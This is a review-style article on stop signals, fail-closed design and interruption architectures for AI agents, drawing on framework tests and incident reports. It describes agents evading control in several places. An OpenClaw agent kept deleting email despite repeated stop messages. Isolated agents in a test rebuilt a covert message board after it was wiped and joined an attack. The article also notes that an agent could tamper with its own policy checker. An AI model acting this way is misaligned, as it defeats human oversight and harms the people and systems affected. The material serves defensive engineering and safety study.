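# Stop signals and fail-closed design for autonomous AI agents

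## How an agent is built and what stopping it involves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, or some other learned policy, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. It works in a loop, sometimes for hours, and often nobody is watching. A stop signal is a message or a change of state meant to make the agent stop its current work. Fail-closed design determines what happens when the component that supervises the agent breaks down. If that component returns no valid response, a fail-closed system refuses or halts the action, while a fail-open system lets it proceed.

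Engineers of railways, lifts and machine tools worked on stop signals and fail-closed design long before AI existed. Agents raise these problems again because they differ from those machines in two ways. One agent's work runs across several programs, usually on computers belonging to several companies, so there is no single power source to cut off. An agent can also read the stop signal.

Stopping an agent is poorly described as a single act because of how the agent's parts fit together. Laws on the subject nevertheless tend to refer to a button. The EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) objects that the button vocabulary treats stopping as one decisive act that takes a machine from running to not running.

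### One turn of the loop

A language model by itself only writes text. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that sends it requests, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, wrote down thirty design decisions met while building one, and supplies a handy vocabulary. A *turn* runs from the message that starts some work until the harness gives control back. It consists of *steps*, and each step is one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow:

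1. The harness assembles a request from its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers.
2. The model replies. If the reply contains a *tool call*, it names a tool and the inputs for it, for example "pay" with a supplier, an amount and an account number.
3. A *supervisor* checks the call. The supervisor can be a set of rules, a monitoring program or a person who clicks Allow, so long as it sits outside the agent and can permit, refuse or halt the action.
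4. If the supervisor permits the call, the harness runs the tool, using whatever passwords and keys the tool needs.
5. The harness puts the result into its next request to the model, and another step begins.

The turn normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool. A step limit (about 100 in Joshi's harness), a spending cap, a fault or a person pressing Stop can also end it.

Joshi describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". Perez points out that when a model is told to send an email, it only emits a request, and the program that holds the email account does the sending. Even a reply in which the model refuses to be shut down has no effect until some program executes it. So whatever the model writes, a halt can always be imposed before a program acts on it. But stopping the model does not stop requests that the harness has already started to carry out.

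Step 4 contains the *commit point*, the moment after which the tool that caused an outside effect can no longer withdraw it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the examples of handing over an email for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment. Preparing the payment or leaving it in a queue comes before the commit point. A stop prevents the effect only if it arrives before that point; afterward, people can only repair the damage by asking for a refund or sending a correction.

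An approval can also become invalid between the check in step 3 and the commit point. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release with its owner's approval. The owner then revokes the approval, but the release itself has not changed, so it still passes a check on its version number and the service delivers it. Santos-Grueiro also examined seventeen fixed security advisories from three deployed agent products. In five, an approval had survived a change in the facts behind it, such as a rewritten script. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered the action that the product executed.

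### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a company gives an agent 200 supplier invoices to pay. For each one, the agent calls a payment service and then writes an entry in the company's ledger. The agent has also started a second agent, called a *helper*, which works ahead of it, reading the scanned invoices and copying each supplier, amount and bank account into a shared list. A policy checker inspects every payment before it goes out. While the agent is paying invoice 83, someone in the finance department sees something odd and presses Stop.

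The status of invoice 83 depends on the timing of the stop, which nobody in the finance department can see. If the harness has not yet sent the payment request, nothing has happened. If the service has received the request but not captured the money, a cancellation may still work. If the service has captured the money, the payment has gone through but is missing from the ledger, because the stop prevented the agent from recording it. An agent that then restarts on Monday and relies on the ledger will pay the invoice a second time.

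A stop signal may not get through, either because the harness is waiting on a slow reply from a payment service or because the signal is queued behind ordinary messages.

A stop signal does not always end the work. Joshi requires a harness that has accepted a stop to start no more tools, create no more model requests, withdraw every open approval question, and stop its helpers. Open questions must be withdrawn because a late click on an Allow button still on screen could otherwise run the step. Joshi's own harness did not pass every test. In all three runs where it was interrupted during a 30-second command without its interactive window, it immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work.

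A stop can also leave work in a bad state, such as a payment without a ledger entry, even if every program has halted. The supervisor itself may fail. If the policy checker crashes at invoice 83 and nobody presses stop, the harness must either pay the other 117 invoices unchecked or hold them all. And if the stop reaches the model as a message, the agent may not comply, because its instructions also tell it to finish the batch.

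### What "stop" can mean

The word "stop" covers at least five operations. A *pause* is a stop after which the work is expected to resume. The harness saves its place at invoice 83 and waits, usually for a person's decision. Cancelling a task abandons the payment run but leaves the agent available for other jobs. A timeout is a cancellation triggered by a clock. Most of the agent frameworks Khan examined offer a pause for approval, and users can cancel a run or set a time limit through either the framework or the underlying programming language.

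Ending a process goes further, because the operating system removes the running program without its cooperation. But the operating system can only do this on its own machine. The payment service will still process any request it has already received, and a person or another program can restart the agent. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an OpenAI cybersecurity test that became public in July 2026. Agents meant to be isolated from one another had used a shared software repository as a message board. The experiments were halted and the repository wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Roughly 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

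Withdrawing an agent's credentials leaves it running but takes away its power to act. The invoice agent can still write payment requests, but the payment service rejects them. *Airlock*, a control system built by Zhan and colleagues, separates revocation from pausing. Its operators can reversibly pause a task or a single queued message, or permanently revoke a permission or credential. Revocation also needs to account for sub-agents, which may hold credentials passed down to them. In the legal and technical scheme of *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, throughout the chain of sub-agents.

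Shutting a model down is the bluntest of the five. The provider stops answering requests, and every agent that depends on the model loses it at once. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality and, according to Perez, withdrew both models from everyone. A shutdown does not recall tool calls that a harness has already issued, and it may not end the run. Joshi notes that harnesses commonly switch to a backup model when the usual one is unavailable, so the agent might keep paying the invoices with another vendor's model choosing its actions.

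No stop of any kind undoes the first 82 payments.

When an agent has a helper, the operator also has to decide how much to stop. Suppose the helper has copied a wrong bank account into the shared list. Killing only the helper leaves the main agent paying that account, while killing everything also stops the correct payments. Zhan and colleagues measured the effects of this choice in a smart-home system. A planning agent had issued a corrupted schedule, an assistant had read it and was switching a desk lamp for users, and an unrelated automation agent was running two other devices. The alarm came fifteen seconds after the assistant began serving users. With no intervention, an average of 13 lamp commands based on the bad schedule went through after the alarm, over five runs. Blocking the schedule at its source still let 13 through. Blocking every device stopped them all, but also stopped all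 10 of the automation agent's legitimate commands. *Airlock*, which records what each agent has read and blocks only the actions that the bad data reached, stopped the lamp commands and let all 10 legitimate ones through. That result assumes that the alarm correctly identified the faulty output and that no agent is adapting its behaviour to get around the controls.

### Older machinery

The closest precedent for the Stop button is the emergency stop on industrial machines. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, one human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and the stop must override all other functions. Machine standards also distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled shutdown. An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the hazard and pressing the button. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a Boston-area station and died ten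 days later. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee pressed it.

A dead man's switch removes that dependence for one danger, the loss of the operator. The train or mower runs only while somebody holds down a handle or pedal, and it stops when they let go.

Fail-closed design rests on the *fail-safe* principle, that a device's own failure should leave it harmless. On a train, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. Electricians wire emergency-stop buttons so that current flows until someone presses the button, which means a broken wire has the same effect as a press. Railways also wrote the principle into their rules for people. Crews used to warn a following train by clipping small explosive charges to the rail, and Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which told drivers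 to treat silence as a danger signal if no signal followed the bang.

A fail-safe device can still fail, because its designer has to guess how things will go wrong. In 2003, near Sydney, a train driver died of a heart attack and his slumped body kept the dead man's pedal pressed down. Attackers can also target the safety equipment itself. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant, written to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, can't safely stop.

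Software also lacks a physical force that stops it when a component fails. Compressed air or a spring applies a train's brakes, but when a policy checker crashes, the harness just receives no answer. What the harness does next depends on its code, and the programmer may not have thought about that case.

### Cooperative and enforced stops

None of this machinery works against its own brakes. As Perez puts it, a train resists stopping only through momentum. With agents, we have to ask whether a given stop needs the agent's consent.

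A *cooperative stop* works only if the agent chooses to obey it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) presents one, a small open standard that lets a server send a "halt" message mid-task to an agent that has legitimately logged in. The agent's login stays valid, so only its own response to the message makes it stop. Software or hardware outside the agent carries out an *enforced stop*, whatever the agent chooses. For example, the harness can refuse to run further tool calls, or the payment service can reject the agent's key. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial version, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking credentials. The company promises that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade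 it.

Users can't tell how a Stop button works from its label. One button might add a sentence to the conversation and rely on the model to stop, while an identical one in another product locks the harness.

For anything dangerous, enforcement is probably better than cooperation. Perez concludes that neither instructions nor training can reliably guarantee a stop, so it has to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. But an agent that accepts the stop can write the ledger entry for invoice 83, tell the helper and note where it got to, whereas an enforced stop leaves the invoice in whatever state it was in. Enforcement also covers only the actions that pass through the controlled point, so it works fully only if every action with an outside effect must pass through that point, a requirement known as complete mediation. If the invoice agent can also reach the company's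 bank through a logged-in browser, revoking its key to the payment service does not prevent the next payment.

Most of the engineering work concerns enforced stops: giving the stop signal priority, handling actions already under way, deciding how to treat a supervisor failure, and reaching a condition that is safe to stay in. Cooperation is studied separately, through tests on current language models and through theory, including work on the off-switch problem, which concerns when a goal-directed agent would have reason to let itself be switched off. An enforced stop also depends on cooperation if the agent can reach the controls. For example, if the invoice agent has command-line access to the machine that runs the policy checker, and permission to change what runs there, the stop is enforced only as long as the agent leaves the checker alone.

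## Giving a stop signal priority over work in progress

Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop "shall override all other functions in all operating modes of the machine" (ISO, 1996). The 2015 edition keeps this rule and requires the stop to be available at all times (ISO, 2015). Under both editions, however, the stop must not disable other protective functions, such as the means of releasing a trapped person.

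Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* requires engineers to give the emergency-stop command priority over all other commands and to make sure the safety controller processes it in every cycle. The controller runs the same short program repeatedly, so a button press waits at most one pass. An agent's harness has no such cycle. It sends a request to a model or runs a tool, then waits for the result, which can take minutes.

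*Preemption* means interrupting work in progress so that something of higher priority takes effect first. A stop signal preempts an agent's work if, after accepting the signal, the harness interrupts what is running and starts nothing new in the stopped work, even if more is queued. The harness must do both without waiting for ordinary work to finish or needing the model's agreement.

### A stop is not one more message

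Most agents accept new messages while they work, but that doesn't mean a message can stop them. OpenClaw is an agent that people instruct through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and its *Command queue* documentation describes several ways of handling a message that arrives mid-run. In the default mode, "steer", the model receives the message only after the current batch of tool calls finishes. In "followup" mode, the message waits until the run is over. Only "interrupt", which the documentation marks as legacy, aborts the active run, and it then immediately starts a new run on the newest message. If that message is "stop", the model still has to interpret it.

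A queue can also lose a message. By default, OpenClaw holds at most 20 waiting messages per session, then drops the oldest and keeps a summary of them. Under another setting it rejects the newest, so if an operator already had 20 messages waiting, a stop order sent next would never enter the queue.

In February 2026 Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete, and to do nothing until told. The inbox was so large that the harness replaced the older conversation with a summary, and the instruction to wait got lost. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of the chat. Yue typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, while the agent kept issuing commands to trash email. Yue had to run to the computer to end it. The messages did not interrupt the agent's work, and the screenshot doesn't show whether they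 were stuck in a queue or the model read them and carried on.

OpenClaw's help page now lists all three phrases among those that abort a task when a user sends them as a standalone message. This is an improvement, but a fixed list is a fragile way to recognise a stop request, since "Stop, you're deleting everything" probably still counts as conversation. Replit, a service for building software with an agent, has separate controls for messages and stops, so it doesn't need to infer from a message's wording whether the user wants to stop. Queued messages run after the active turn, and a Stop button interrupts it.

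### How the harness puts the signal first

A stop signal needs its own channel so that it never waits behind ordinary messages. Joshi compares two ways of delivering one. A keystroke or operating-system signal is simple but doesn't include a reason. A dedicated stop request can skip the queue and identify the person who sent it, but both ends must follow a shared protocol. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override outside the agent's reasoning loop, as system-level privileges. The halt notice that Munirathinam tested does not meet this recommendation when it arrives in the output of the agent's own commands, because it is then a cooperative stop, which depends on the agent to comply.

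A channel only delivers the stop signal. When a user clicks stop in Slack, Slack halts any reply the app is streaming into the chat and sends the app a separate event, described in Slack's *agent session stopped*. The app itself must stop the underlying work. If it has no code to handle the event, the work continues even though the reply has stopped.

The harness should then record the stop as a *latch*, a state that stays set. A component that is busy when the signal arrives can miss an event, but it will detect the latched state at its next check. Machine builders use the same arrangement. In the diagram in ISO's 1996 text, a person triggers the stop and later resets it, and the machinery can be restarted only after the reset. The reset itself does not restart the machinery. Leuze, a maker of safety equipment, adds that a person must perform the reset deliberately.

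In software, the latch must also survive a harness restart. Joshi describes a corner case in which a crash marker remains after a deliberate stop, so the restarted harness resumes the work that somebody had stopped.

A latch has no effect until the harness reads it. If the harness reads it only between turns, the invoice agent may pay all 200 invoices before the next check, and the model's behaviour normally determines when a turn ends. Checking once per step is better, but a step can contain several tool calls, and some can still run if the latch is set after the check. A stronger design reads the latch before every model request and every tool call.

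*Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding-agent engine whose response to an interrupt depends on which of four phases it arrives in. If the model has replied but no tool has started, the engine fills in a cancellation placeholder for every planned call, because some model services reject a conversation in which a tool call has no result. If the interrupt arrives just before a particular tool starts, the engine skips that tool. While a tool is running, the engine distinguishes a user's refusal, which it keeps in the conversation history, from an ordinary abort. After the tools have finished, it discards unfinished results and does not begin another step.

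Checking for a stop before every payment still leaves a small gap, because the stop can arrive a millisecond after the harness finds the latch clear, while the payment is going out. Airlock (Zhan and colleagues) closes this gap with a lock, which only one program can hold at a time. The gateway for outside actions takes the lock, checks that the action is still allowed, and logs it before carrying it out. An incoming stop command needs the same lock. If the stop takes the lock first, the gateway refuses the payment. Otherwise, the payment is already in the log when the stop takes effect.

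If a command is already running on the same machine as the harness when the stop signal arrives, the harness can kill the whole *process group*, meaning the command and the programs it launched. Other running tool calls can be stopped this way only if the tool supports cancellation. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that passes on a cancellation token, but only to tools written to support it. The token is a small object that a tool can check to see whether it should quit.

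Zhan and colleagues surveyed the official documentation and released code of seven agent frameworks and protocols and found similar limits. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a cancelled tool stops at the next point where its code pauses to wait for something, but a tool written without such points keeps running. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and number of iterations. Khan measured the resulting leaks in running frameworks.

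Some designs deliberately let running calls finish. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a system that executes an agent's plan as a graph of steps. A user's message triggers what the paper calls preemption. Running steps complete normally, but no new ones start until a "reflection" step has considered the message, and that step may decide to continue the plan. This is a sensible way to let a user steer, but it treats the message as a request to reconsider, which is weaker than a stop.

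### How long a stop takes

The time from pressing Stop to the last effect of the stopped work has three parts:

*stop time = delivery time + waiting time to the next check + time for work already in flight*

Delivery ends when the component that enforces the stop receives the signal. The wait ends when that component acts on it. The last part ends when every call that had already started has finished, failed or lost the ability to change anything. The slowest part limits how fast a stop can be, and shortening one part does not shorten the others.

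Control commands usually arrive quickly, but they can take longer when the system is busy. Zhan and colleagues planned for 400 milliseconds per command because 99% of commands in pilot runs had arrived within 329 milliseconds at the slowest site. In the main runs, it took 2,299 milliseconds for 99% of commands to arrive at the busiest site. That delay was tolerable in their smart home, where the first lamp command worth preventing typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm, but it would be too long for an agent that trades shares.

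Now suppose the invoice agent uses a script that pays invoices 81 to 100 in one tool call. Each invoice takes thirty seconds, so the call takes ten minutes. Someone presses Stop after one minute, just as the script starts on invoice 83, and the signal takes two seconds to deliver. The remaining hundred invoices would also take thirty seconds each.

| What the harness does | Stop time | Invoices that can still go out |
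|---|---|---|
| Checks only between turns | 59 minutes | 118 |
| Checks before every model request and tool call | 9 minutes | 18 |
| Also checks every second during a call, and needs 5 seconds to kill it | 8 seconds | 1 |
| Does all of this, but the script runs at the payment company, which offers no cancellation | 9 minutes | 18 |

The second and fourth rows give the same result for different reasons. In the second, the harness waits nine minutes for its next check. In the fourth, it acts within seconds and could truthfully report that the agent has stopped, but the payments are already being processed on someone else's computer. More frequent checks would fix the second case but not the fourth.

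The simplest remedy for both is to make the calls smaller. If the harness sends one payment per call, it has a chance to stop every thirty seconds, wherever the payment runs. This adds traffic, and it adds model requests if the model has to request each payment separately.

### The stop invariant, clause by clause

Joshi states the requirements for a stop as an *invariant*, a condition that should hold in every case. Each of its five clauses has a tag for the evidence from Joshi's own harness. "Tested" means a test existed and passed, and "Open" means the point was unresolved or a run had shown it false.

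- (a) After the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts and the harness creates no model request. Tested.
- (b) The harness withdraws every open approval request of the turn. Tested.
- (c) The helpers stop, and they report who stopped them. Tested.
- (d) The model later receives only true information about what happened. Open.
- (e) The program runs its closing routines and exits with the correct status code. Open.

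Clause (d) matters because the model plans from the conversation history when work resumes. A false entry there can lead to the same double payment as a missing ledger entry. Joshi therefore wants separate wording for calls that never ran, calls that didn't finish, calls that another agent stopped, and calls that nobody refused.

Clauses (d) and (e) failed in the trial described in the previous section, where a command ran to completion after the harness had reported it aborted. That false report breaks (d). The program then exited after about 30 seconds with status code 0, which conventionally means success, and that breaks (e). Clause (a) held, since no new model request followed. A stop that arrived while the model was still writing its reply took effect at once in the only run where this was tested. Surprisingly, killing the whole harness worked better than pressing the Stop key. When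 Joshi killed it four seconds into the same kind of command, the command stopped too in all three runs.

The trial also exposes a gap in the invariant. Clause (a) forbids new tools from starting, but none of the five clauses requires a running tool to end. Joshi lists killing the process group as an option, and the accompanying test checks for surviving processes. But a harness could let the payment script run through to invoice 100 and still satisfy every clause as written, provided it reported this to the model afterwards. A sixth clause should probably require every running call to end within a stated time, or the harness to report it as still running.

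Testing this takes patience because a stop signal races against the agent's other operations. In the proposed test, Stop is pressed before a request is sent, during a reply, while an approval request is open, during a slow closing routine, while a tool is running, and during the wait before a retry. The approval and closing-routine cases are repeated thirty times each to catch failures that depend on timing. One of the harness's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

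One person built, tested and scored this single harness. Of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist, 11 held, 14 did not, including the stop, and 5 were not tested. The stop seems to matter in ordinary use, since one user's logs from about three weeks record 320 completed turns and 40 that the user stopped.

### Seven places to intervene and six ways to do it

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, asks more generally where a supervisor can step in and what it can do there. In this design, the reasoning plane decides whether an action is acceptable. Four other planes enforce the decision with tools that companies already own, controlling network connections, identities and logins, the machines that run the software, and access to data.

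The supervisor is present at seven *mediation points*:

1. Plan formation: the agent settles on paying the whole batch.
2. Context retrieval: it fetches the scanned invoices.
3. Tool selection: it chooses the payment tool.
4. Argument generation: it fills in supplier, amount and account.
5. Action commit: the payment request leaves the system.
6. Output return: the payment service's response comes back.
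7. Audit emission: the system seals its record of the payment.

The fifth is the commit point under another name.

At each point, the supervisor can choose among six *interruption primitives*. *Pause* suspends the agent until some condition holds. *Escalate* passes the decision to a person or a more senior system and waits for the response. *Narrow* lets the agent continue with tighter permissions, such as a lower spending limit. *Modify* rewrites the action before it is executed. *Defer* holds an action until something else has happened, such as a check on the machine that will run it. *Rollback* returns the agent to an earlier saved state and compensates for what the agent has done since, for example by requesting refunds. Tallam argues that an ordinary permission system, which can only allow or deny, is the special case of a supervisor that sits at point 5 and can only allow an action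 or pause it forever.

None of the six is a plain, final stop. An operator who wants one has to build it from an indefinite pause. Pause, as Tallam defines it, can also have a time limit, after which the agent resumes. If a pause on invoice 83 has a one-hour limit and nobody in the finance department intervenes within the hour, the agent pays the invoice. Defer handles its deadline more safely, because the supervisor makes a new decision when the deadline arrives.

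None of the seven points lies inside a running tool call, which is where the invoice example most needs one. Between point 5, when the agent launches the payment script, and point 6, when the script returns, ten minutes pass and eighteen or more payments go out. The design works well if each call is short and has one effect, but for long calls it also needs a way to interrupt the tool while it is running.

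Rollback requires the most support from the surrounding software. At the commit point, the system must save the request, a checkpoint of the agent's state, and an *idempotency token*, a unique label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. These records take up storage, and some effects, such as a sent email, cannot be undone. Other agents may also have relied on an effect before the supervisor undoes it. Tallam argues for the design but does not formally prove it. The working prototype covers only the decision-making core, which takes a few millionths of a second per decision. Frequent checking therefore adds almost no computation, but nobody has yet tested the whole architecture on live agents.

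### Revoke first, clean up afterwards

Even when a running call takes time to kill, the harness can take away its power immediately. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma et al., 2026) applies this idea to the servers that run language models. It describes RETIRE, a system built at NVIDIA to handle cases where a user changes an instruction while the model is still working on the old one.

Servers normally handle a stop signal by aborting the old request and submitting a new one. But an abort doesn't recall text already queued for delivery or halt a computation the graphics processor has begun. In 18 ordinary aborts, applications still received 170 *tokens* (words or parts of words) from the abandoned replies. In one test with a long input, the server took 3.2 seconds to reach a point where it could switch to the new request.

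RETIRE gives each attempt at a piece of work a version number. It separates the *authority* of a version, meaning its permission to publish output or change stored state, from the memory and computing time that the version occupies. A change of plan then goes through five stages:

1. ADVANCE raises the current version number. From then on the server rejects any output that carries the old number, even at the last moment before delivery.
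2. FENCE stops launching old work and brings running computation to a safe point.
3. ALIGN picks out finished intermediate results that the new version can reuse, because both versions begin with the same text.
4. RESUME starts the new version.
5. RECLAIM frees the old version's memory in the background.

Zhang and colleagues summarize the order as "revoke first, preserve second". The old work may keep running for a while after the first stage, but nothing it produces gets out.

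The second stage improved most, with its time for a long input falling from 3,213 to 129 milliseconds. The baseline measurements also illustrate the middle term of the stop-time formula. An ordinary server needed 0.7 seconds to reach its next stopping point when it processed input in blocks of about 4,000 tokens, 1.5 seconds with blocks of 8,000, and 3.9 seconds with blocks of 16,000. The complete change of plan improved less. The time until the new version's first token fell by a median of 17.1%, from roughly 1.13 to 0.95 seconds. Faster cancellation alone reduced it by 5.6%, and reuse alone by 10.3%.

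The difference grows when changes come quickly. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes from a month of interruptions recorded from a coding agent, which included 24 changes of plan in three bursts. Ordinary aborts delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final versions produced any output. RETIRE delivered no obsolete tokens, and all nine produced output. When nobody interrupts, the extra checks slow text generation by about 1%. The replay used artificial inputs, so it supports conclusions about timing but not about the quality of the agents' work.

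RETIRE replaces one piece of work with another. A final stop has no replacement to start, so only the revoking and cleanup steps would apply. RETIRE also controls only the model's output, and Zhang and colleagues leave control of outside actions to the agent's own software.

The same order of operations still applies. The invoice agent's harness could first have the payment service reject the agent's key, then kill the script, and then record where the agent left off. The script's next payment would fail even if killing the script took a minute.

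### Conflicting stops, open approvals and interrupted clean-up

Suppose a security engineer suspects tampering and revokes all of an agent's permissions. A second later, a finance officer presses Pause to keep the agent's place at invoice 83. RETIRE resolves conflicts in favor of the newest version. That suits changes of plan but would be dangerous here, because the later, milder order would weaken the earlier one. A better model is Joshi's test for conflicting permission rules, in which the strongest refusal wins in every combination. Each stop order would need its own latch, and work would resume only after every latch was released. The finance officer could then lift the pause without lifting the engineer's revocation.

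Machinery standards already recognise a limit to following the strictest order. Leuze notes that an emergency stop must not impair other safety functions, including those of neighbouring machines. If another agent is using the same payment key to cancel fraudulent transfers, revoking that key also stops the cancellations. Protective work therefore needs separate credentials, set up before an emergency.

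A stop can also arrive while the harness is waiting for a manager to approve invoice 83. The harness can reliably refuse a late tap on Allow only if each request has its own identifier, so that the tap cannot match another open request. Reporting the stop correctly to the model is harder. *Agentao* describes turning both denied and cancelled calls into results that tell the model not to retry a denied action by other means. This is sound after a refusal but could mislead the model after a stop, because nobody refused invoice 83, and an agent that resumes on Monday might leave a legitimate supplier unpaid. Joshi counts a stop reported as "denied, do not retry" as a fault, and *Sema Code* avoids it by treating refusals and aborts separately. The resumed agent should ask for approval again, since the old request has lapsed.

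Clean-up is the hardest case for a strict rule that no tool may start after a stop. Under that rule, the harness can't write the ledger entry for a payment that went through a moment earlier. The stop itself should therefore include writing that entry, as a fixed routine with its own time limit that the harness runs without consulting the model. Pressing Stop again should not interrupt the routine, because the latch is already set. Many command-line programs instead quit immediately on a second Ctrl-C. An operator may sometimes need that, but it should be a separate command with a warning.

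Some of the clean-up after a stop needs no authority. In the replay by Zhang and colleagues, new changes of plan kept arriving before the server had cleared the old ones. With ordinary aborts, as many as 22 obsolete executions were active at once, and three streams were still not cleared after 180 seconds. RETIRE finished its clean-up in about a millisecond, and new interruptions never had to wait for it because the old versions could no longer act. Writing a ledger entry does require a login, but only to the ledger, so the harness can revoke the payment service key as soon as the stop arrives and leave the ledger login valid until the entry for invoice 83 is written.

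## Actions that continue after a stop is reported

When someone in the finance department presses Stop, it matters much more whether money keeps leaving the company's account than whether a program is still running. A stop is therefore best defined by its effects: after the harness reports it, no further action of that run takes effect. A harness can meet this definition while a cancelled script is still computing, as long as the script never passes another commit point. It can also fail the definition after every program on its own machine has ended, as happened with the script that ran at the payment company.

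Testing whether an agent keeps acting after a reported stop requires a reliable order of events. Joshi notes that one stop test counted requests as coming after the stop when they occurred in the same millisecond, and recommends comparing sequence numbers instead of timestamps.

### Four clauses

Khan divides the definition into four clauses, one for each kind of stop that agent frameworks offer. A framework is ready-made harness software on which developers build agents.

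- B1, approval: while a run waits for a person's decision, no action subject to that decision takes effect.
- B2, rejection: an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- B3, resumption: when the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- B4, cancellation and timeout: once the caller has learned that the run has stopped, nothing more from the run takes effect.

All four apply at the commit point, so a tool may keep preparing a payment during a pause. None of them requires anyone to make a decision, so a run that waits forever for an answer satisfies all four.

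No vendor states these clauses explicitly. Khan infers them from feature names and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes the ability to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". This wording suggests that the whole run pauses. Khan agrees that unrelated branches of a run should continue while one branch waits, and is concerned only with actions that the operator believes are on hold. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say whether any particular gap is a bug.

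### Six frameworks and four failures

Khan tested LangGraph (Python and JavaScript), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. Each probe is a tiny program in which plain functions stand in for the agent's steps and write a line to a log at the commit point. The probes contain no language model, so any failure comes from the framework. Khan decided beforehand which log entries would count as a violation, so each probe has a yes-or-no result.

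| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
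| CrewAI | Has no approval before the action | Not tested | Yes | The report comes only after the action lands |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Khan calls the first failure a *sibling leak* and ranks it as the most serious. Suppose the model requests payments for invoices 83 and 84 in the same reply, and the harness pauses to ask a manager about 83. The pause suspends only the branch handling 83, so the payment for 84 goes out while the manager is still reading. If the manager rejects the whole batch, it is too late to stop that payment. A faster answer would not help, because the framework completes the current step, including the parallel payment, before it returns control to anyone who could object. In one LangGraph demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

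To test whether this depended on the probe's design, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval leaked. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions placed behind the approval. So a developer who puts a payment behind its own approval gets the expected protection. The danger is in assuming that the approval also pauses everything else, particularly where the model decides which actions run in parallel.

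An action repeats on resume when the framework restarts a step from its beginning. If one step pays invoice 83 and then asks the manager whether to continue, LangGraph reruns the whole step after the manager says yes, and the supplier receives the money twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions the restart. The three frameworks that avoid this problem save finished work.

Cancellation fails when a tool runs on a separate thread, a strand of the program that Python can't safely interrupt from outside. The harness stops waiting for the thread and reports the run as cancelled, but the thread keeps running and sends the payment for invoice 83 a moment later. Tools written to be interruptible stopped cleanly in all of Khan's Python tests, but they kept running in LangGraph.js because JavaScript can't interrupt this kind of operation once it has begun.

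Timeouts fail in much the same way. Suppose the harness stops waiting for a payment after 30 seconds, but the payment goes through at second 34. If the agent assumes the payment failed and retries, it pays twice. OpenAI's SDK prevents this by not allowing time limits on tools it cannot interrupt.

Every framework had at least one of the four failures, but only the sibling leak and the cancellation failure appeared wherever Khan could test for them. The other two are evidently avoidable. Khan also ran the probes on Temporal, an engine that records each completed action so that long jobs can survive a crash. Temporal did not repeat actions, but it still ran a parallel action during an approval wait, actions still took effect after timeouts, and cancellation worked only for tools that regularly reported back to the engine. Temporal's documentation includes no guarantee against these behaviors,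 so Khan does not count them as broken promises.

### How often models trigger the leak

A model can start a sibling leak only if it puts several actions in one reply. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential action and two harmless lookups, and gave each task to five models 100 times. On the most reliable connection to each model, GPT-4o put the consequential action and a lookup in the same reply in 14% of the runs that used the action, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek in none.

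Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three most provocative tasks, for 300 runs per model. The action took effect during the approval pause in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek, a total of 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. The action leaked every time a model combined the calls. The test program always placed the consequential action beside the approval and never behind it, and Khan accepts that the leak then follows almost directly from how LangGraph schedules its work. The uncertain part was how often models would combine the calls, and those rates may not carry over to newer models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

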